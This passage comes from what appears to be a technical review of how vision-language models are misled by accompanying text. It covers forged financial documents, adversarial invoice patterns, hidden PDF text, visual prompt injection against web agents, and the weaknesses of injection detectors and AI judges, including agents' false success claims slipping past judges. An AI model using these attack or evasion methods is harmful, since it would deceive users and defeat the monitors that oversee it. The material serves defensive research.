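Identifiers were mismatched in 101 of the 132 files, and software that compared every identifier could probably have found many more of these mismatches. It would also flag honest applicants who have several accounts, and the study could not measure false alarms because it included no genuine files. The reviewers may have been less thorough than a lender's own staff, because they received $25 or $30 for work advertised as taking one to three hours, or roughly one to four minutes per file. The authors work for a company that sells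 document-fraud detection, as do some of the people who wrote *AIForge-Doc*, *DocForge-Bench* and *GPT4o-Receipt*.

No model reviewed these packages, so we can't use the 10.6% to compare people with VLMs. The receipt comparisons are not quite even either, because Zhang and colleagues' 30 human participants judged only appearance, while the models also had instructions to check the arithmetic. The participants distinguished real from generated receipts by appearance better than any model, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave better final verdicts. ChannelNews reports that people were right 50.1% of the time on the later GPT-Image-2 forgeries.

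### One bank statement, three forgeries

Suppose a genuine bank statement for March 2025 has an opening balance of £1,200, deposits of £3,100, withdrawals of £2,650 and a closing balance of £1,650. One forger raises the closing balance to £4,650. Another changes the year in the heading to 2026 so that the statement looks recent. A third uses an image generator to make a whole page for an account that doesn't exist.

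| Forgery | Reading the page | Checking consistency | Looking for edited pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed total | Returns £4,650 | Catches it, since 1,200 + 3,100 − 2,650 = 1,650 | May catch it, but unreliable on AI edits |
| Changed date | Returns 2026 | Catches it only if transactions or other papers show the true year | May catch it, but unreliable on AI edits |
| Generated page | Returns the invented details | Catches it if the figures or identifiers conflict | Finds no boundary between old and new; a detector of generated images might help |

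If a false page is consistent throughout, its image may contain no sign that it is false. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend getting records directly from the bank or employer when a decision requires confidence in their origin. The original file can also contain evidence missing from a picture of it. In their study, some payslips still had the real holder's name in the PDF's bookmarks, which no reviewer mentioned and a screenshot would not show.

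Identity documents also have physical features that can be checked. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* reports that generated documents had unstable lettering and overly smooth textures, and failed to reproduce security features. It concludes that people may overestimate the risk of such forgeries, especially where verification examines material and texture. The paper dates from December 2025, before the GPT-Image-2 tests.

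### Which failures are text dominance

Most of the missed edits are not clear cases of text dominance. When GPT-4o misses a changed telephone number, it may never have detected the faint traces around the digits, in which case there was no visual evidence for the text to override. A model that calls nearly every page genuine, as Llama 4 Scout did with receipts, may simply have a high threshold for reporting forgery.

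A model would clearly show text dominance if it could read £1,650 on a statement shown alone but reported £4,650 when the application form gave that balance. Deng and colleagues tested this kind of conflict by pairing scanned documents with false descriptions. A model might also report the correct sum in place of a wrong printed total, hiding the error that would have exposed the forgery.

The forgery benchmarks don't separate problems with resolution or search from cases where text overrides the visual evidence. To do so, researchers could show the model an enlarged crop of the altered field, then the full page, both alone and with true, false or neutral text from an application. If the model detects the change in the crop but misses it on the full page without added text, the likely problem is resolution or search. If it misses the change only when the false text is present, the text has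 overridden the visual evidence.

### Documents aimed at the reading model

A forger can also target the model instead of a human reader. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) tested attacks on Pix2Struct and Donut, two models that answer questions about documents without separate OCR software. In its example, a small computed pattern in the corner of an invoice makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer. The printed figures remain correct, so a person reading the invoice gets the right answer, but an automated payment system could act on the wrong one. This isn't text dominance, because the misleading pattern contains no words.

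Whether hidden instructions reach the model depends on how software handles the file. A PDF can contain text that is invisible on the page, such as text the same colour as the background. Software that extracts the text would pass it to the model with the rest, while a VLM that received only an image of the page might never detect it. Inspecting the image therefore doesn't protect a system that also reads the extracted text. The forgery benchmarks above test false content, not hidden commands, so a high score on them is no evidence that a model would resist an instruction hidden in a form or research paper.

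## Trials of ways to reduce reliance on text

Several researchers who measured text dominance also tried to reduce it, for example by warning the judge, hiding the log or blurring subtitles. Larger trials have tested two other approaches. In one, a model describes the image before it receives any accompanying text. In the other, software scans pages for injected instructions before an agent acts on them.

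### A witness that doesn't see the text

In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang split each judgement into two calls to the same model *M*. In the first call, a "witness" receives the image *v* and the question *q* and writes a report *w*, which includes its confidence. In the second, an "arbiter" receives the question, the accompanying text *t* and the report, but not the image:

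*w* = *M*(*v*, *q*)

*a* = *M*(*q*, *t*, *w*).

The arbiter is instructed to favour the witness's report over contradicting text when the witness's confidence is above 0.7. It may rely on the text when the confidence is below 0.4 or the witness couldn't see the relevant detail. The text can still influence the arbiter, but it can't change what the witness reports.

The researchers tested six models on 998 cases in April and May 2026. Half the cases use ordinary photographs and half use unusual images from WHOOPS, such as ice cream in a microwave. For each image, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question and true, false and irrelevant sentences to accompany it. For an unusual image, the false sentence describes the scene people would expect. The table gives accuracy on the unusual images, with the false sentence present in every column except the first.

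| Model | Image alone | Image and text together | Together, stronger instruction to favour the image | Two calls, witness sees the text | Two calls, witness doesn't |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 50.5% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 80.8% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 62.3% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
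| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 68.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 76.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

Most of GPT-5.1's gain came from the two-call procedure itself and appeared even when the witness saw the text. Hiding the text from the witness added another 20.5 points. For four other models, hiding it added only 3.5 to 8.2 points, and it lowered Kimi-K2.5's score by about five. Kimi-K2.5 did best with a single call and a stronger instruction, and Qwen3 Instruct did best with the image and text together.

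The instruction to favour the visual report matters a great deal, since a two-call version without it raised GPT-5.1's accuracy only to 11.8%. When the model instead listed the visual and textual evidence separately before answering, all in a single call, its accuracy reached 73.5%. This took less time than the witness method, which takes about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary call.

The results also depend on the source of the false text. When GPT-4o rewrote it for 100 of the unusual images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with the image and text together, compared with 7.9% with the original text. The witness method still raised GPT-5.1's score, to 85.0%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3 Instruct scored 84% to 89% with the image and text together and 68% to 85% with the witness method.

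The questions may exaggerate the problem. Many are about what is usual, such as "What food is usually heated in a microwave?" "Leftovers" is a reasonable answer, but the scoring accepts only the food shown in the image, which is ice cream. Lietzow and colleagues asked similar questions about colours and counted the usual colour as correct. Also, only the prompt with text included an instruction to favour the image. This could explain why a false sentence seemed to raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 8.6% to 52.3%.

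The ordinary photographs avoid this ambiguity because the expected answer is also the visible one. False text lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on these photographs from 64.0% to 39.1%, so the text did mislead it. But an operator asking what happened in a particular image shouldn't expect a 76-point gain from a witness.

A witness can also lose details. Qwen3 Instruct correctly identified a cricket when given the image and text together, but answered "grasshopper or katydid" with the witness method. The arbiter can't look at the image again, so it can't recover anything the report leaves out. The method also doesn't keep out words inside the image, since the witness still sees them.

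### Training models to use the image

Deng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on conflicting text greatly reduced errors from false descriptions. Other researchers have changed the training objective. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) notes that training on images can raise the probability of the right answer without the image, p(*y* | *t*), as much as the probability with it, p(*y* | *v*, *t*). It proposes adding a term to the training loss that discourages the model from improving through text alone.

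*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) instead trains the model only on words for which the image is informative. The other words stay in the input but don't count toward the loss. This model was more accurate than the ordinary version when a false description accompanied the image, and about equally accurate without one.

Singla and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct and properly formatted answers. Accuracy rose by 17.1 to 26.7 points on four versions of their benchmark. They froze the vision encoder, so the gain came from changes to the language model. However, the test set was small, and some of the gain may come from better formatting.

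Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the model relies more on the image. Zekun Xu's video model, trained with the same kind of reward, became less sensitive to frame order.

### Detecting injected instructions

A detector gives each page or screenshot a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, which here is the chance that a random attacked page scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose two attacked pages score 0.9 and 0.6, and three clean pages score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The attacked page scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

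Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, compared 12 detectors on attacks against web agents. The best single detector for images was GPT-4o, prompted to look for injections. It caught 94% of the screenshots from VPI-Bench and 75% of those with pop-ups, and wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless images. But it caught none of the screenshots where the attacker used computed pixel changes instead of readable instructions. Flagging an image if any image detector flagged it raised the overall catch rate from 38% to 50%, but also raised the false alarm rate to 13.8%.

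When software checks a page in pieces, each piece also adds a chance of a false alarm. The combined text detector wrongly flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and issue reports. Pages in that set averaged 6.7 of these items, so if the errors are independent, about 15% of harmless pages would trigger an alarm (1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.7).

In *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried a method that needs much less computation and no large model. Their software flags screenshots with unusually little fine texture and uses OCR to look for phrases that prompt an action, such as requests for a password. It caught 66% of attacks on average, compared with 55% for GPT-4o, and took 1.8 seconds per image instead of 14.5. However, it wrongly flagged 14% of harmless screenshots, while GPT-4o flagged none. Its AUC was 0.742.

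Most of these attacks came from research papers. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They rewrote each page to protect privacy, kept the injection unchanged and made a clean copy for comparison. In tests on the text of the pages, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of the clean copies, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 3.8% to 4.8%. However, Claude Opus 5.5's scores on the HTML pages imply that it caught about 80% of the attacks in them, compared with about 97% for GPT-6 Astra.

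Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an injection. A filter with GPT-6 Astra's rates for HTML would catch about 97 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 pages and raise about 14,300 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. Ordinary pages may cause fewer false alarms than these clean copies, many of which come from pages that an earlier filter had flagged. A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on screenshots of the paired pages had a false-alarm rate of 6.1%.

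Researchers also found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while carrying out a task. An agent that can detect attacks therefore won't necessarily resist them.

### What a detector with an AUC of 0.998 detects

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a linear probe to recognise injections from the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On 20 recorded web tasks kept for testing, the probe separated screens with a malicious banner from clean screens with an AUC of 0.998. The researchers then replaced the banner's content while keeping its position, font and colour, and scored the new screens with the same probe.

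| Content of the banner | AUC against clean screens | AUC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text, only a coloured rectangle | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe scored gibberish as highly as malicious instructions, so it was probably detecting the presence of a text banner more than the meaning of the text. If so, a cookie notice on any website could trigger an alarm. The probe may still have been somewhat sensitive to meaning, because the malicious banner scored higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs. But the researchers used only five harmless instructions, and with so few test recordings, the 95% interval for the comparison with gibberish is wide, from 0.33 to 0.65.

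For injections in page code or tool outputs, the researchers found an even simpler shortcut. A classifier using only four numbers, including the change in the prompt's length, reached an AUC of 1.000. The injected prompt was always longer than its clean copy.

Lee and Choi (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, applied a similar control to six VLMs that act as guards for web agents. They edited a real screenshot to include a command that conflicted with the user's request, then replaced the command with text consistent with the request, in the same place and style. This replacement changes the correct verdict from "attack" to "no attack". GPT-5.6 Luna changed its verdict for 79.8% of the attacks it had caught, Qwen3-VL-32B for 69.5% and Gemma-3-27B for only 22.9%. In the remaining cases, the models still answered "attack" although the text was now harmless.

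The models also had to mark the text responsible for an attack. Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout ranked attacks above harmless pages almost equally well, but Qwen both caught and correctly located 42.6% of attacks, compared with 4.7% for Llama. A person who checked the area Llama marked would usually find nothing wrong there and might dismiss a correct alarm.

### New attacks and harmless pop-ups

Detectors often learn the features of a particular attack. When Liu and colleagues trained a text classifier on malicious forum posts, it caught 90% of similar posts and none of the other attacks. Image classifiers sometimes recognised attacks they had not been trained on, but one flagged 20% of harmless screenshots. Rewriting the forum posts without explicit commands lowered another detector's catch rate from 70% to 36%.

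*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested pop-ups that look like ordinary website notices but lead to an attacker's page or file. The screenshot doesn't show where the pop-up's button leads. The detectors taken from WAInjectBench raised no alarms.

The tests used Qwen3-VL-8B as both a browser agent, which also receives a list of page elements, and a computer-use agent, which receives only screenshots. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 89.3% of browser-agent runs and 92.0% of computer-use runs. Three prompts that warned the agent didn't lower these rates. SnapGuard cut them to 15.9% and 24.3%, but nearly all its alarms came from its check for smooth images, and plain borders in the browser screenshots helped trigger that check. When the attacker could revise the pages using feedback from the defence, the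 rates rose to 80.6% and 78.3%.

Retraining one detector on the attack pages stopped every attack in the test. But its false-alarm rate on pop-ups with harmless notices rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for the browser agent and to 38.9% for the computer-use agent. Harmful and harmless pop-ups can look the same in a screenshot, so a detector that learns to block the harmful ones may also block the harmless ones. Software that checks the button's destination can use evidence that isn't in the screenshot.

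### Comparing the remedies

*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) groups remedies into training, changes to decoding, additional visual evidence and revision of the output. Decoding methods change how the model chooses each word, for example by comparing its word probabilities for the original image and a distorted one. They usually need access to the model's internals, so most customers of closed models can't use them. The table covers the remedies that researchers have tested most directly against misleading text.

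| Remedy | What it protects against | Useful information it can lose | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning the model | False logs and descriptions, if the model follows the warning | Help from true text | Large gains for some recent judges of robot video, partial gains for older open judges, none for agents facing pop-ups |
| Withholding text | Any claim left out of the prompt | Records of steps that the image can't show, and context that helps some models | Video judges in a simulated repair loop, and witnesses on still images |
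| Masking in-image text | Captions and labels that OCR can find | Signs, prices and confirmation messages that the question depends on | Subtitles on generated clips, and misleading words in photographs (QuISE) |
| Describing first | Text that would change how the model reads the image | Details missing from the description | Six models on still images, and judges comparing two answers (BIRCH). Xu found that descriptions repeated a misleading subtitle |
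| Retraining | False text similar to the training examples | Some ability to use correct text | Mostly small open models, with uneven transfer to other tasks |
| Filtering | Instructions that resemble known attacks | Harmless pages and pop-ups that it blocks | Many detectors and attacks, including attackers who adapt to the filter |

Adding a warning to the judge's prompt is the easiest remedy to try, but it can make the judge stricter in general. According to Zhao and Yang, Khalifa and colleagues found that prompts warning judges about fabricated progress reports reduced false accepts, but the judges also recognised fewer real successes.

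Withholding the text, as in Xu's least-privilege judging, gives the strongest protection. An operator can combine it with masking, unless the judge has to read words on the screen, such as a confirmation message. In that case, checking the program's stored state directly may work better.

### An audit that an operator can run

An operator can run a small audit to estimate how often a particular judge will fail. Published error rates aren't enough for this because they come from other models, prompts and kinds of text. The operator collects items with known outcomes, such as 100 failures and 100 successes, labelled by people or by a program that checks the final state. The failures should include near misses and come from the agent that the judge will review.

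The judge then receives each item under five conditions, with the same question and settings each time. The design combines Xu's comparison of supporting and contradicting text with the neutral line that Zhao and Yang added.

| Condition | What accompanies the question | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No text | The image | Errors that occur without any added text |
| Neutral text | The image and a line that makes no claim about the outcome | The effect of adding any text, compared with no text |
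| Supporting text | The image and a similar line claiming success | Added false accepts among failures, compared with neutral text |
| Contradicting text | The image and a similar line claiming failure | Added false rejects among successes, compared with neutral text |
| No image | The line claiming success, without the image | Whether the judge reports that the image is missing or gives a verdict anyway |

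The three kinds of line should have the same length and format, and should look like the text the judge will receive in use. The operator should also repeat some calls without changing anything, because a few verdicts change by chance. The same comparison can test in-image text if the operator places banners or labels in the picture. The operator should run a new audit after any change of model, prompt or image size.

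In an invented example, a judge accepts 10 of the 100 failures with no text, 14 with neutral text and 45 with supporting text. The presence of text accounts for four percentage points of the increase, and its supporting content accounts for the other 31. Between neutral and supporting text, 33 verdicts change from reject to accept and two change the other way. The 95% interval for the 31-point increase is then roughly 21 to 41 points, so there is clearly an effect, but its exact size is uncertain.

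Suppose the judge reviews 10,000 items, of which 100 are violations that it should reject. It would miss about 10 violations if none had text. If 20 came with a claim of success and the other 80 had neutral text, it would miss 45% of the 20 and 14% of the 80, or about 20 in total. Someone who controls the text would add the claim to all 100, and the judge would then miss about 45.

Overall accuracy could hide this problem. Suppose the judge accepts 92 of the 100 known successes with no text and 95 with supporting text. If all 10,000 items come with a claim of success, the judge correctly accepts 9,405 of the 9,900 good items and catches 55 of the 100 violations, so its accuracy is 94.6%. Without the text, it accepts 9,108 good items and catches 90 violations, so its accuracy is 92.0%. Adding the text therefore raises accuracy by 2.6 points but also raises the number of missed violations from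 10 to 45.

On these numbers, the judge would catch 35 more violations without the text, but it would wrongly reject 792 good items instead of 495. If people review every rejection, they would have to check 297 more good items, or between eight and nine for each additional violation caught.
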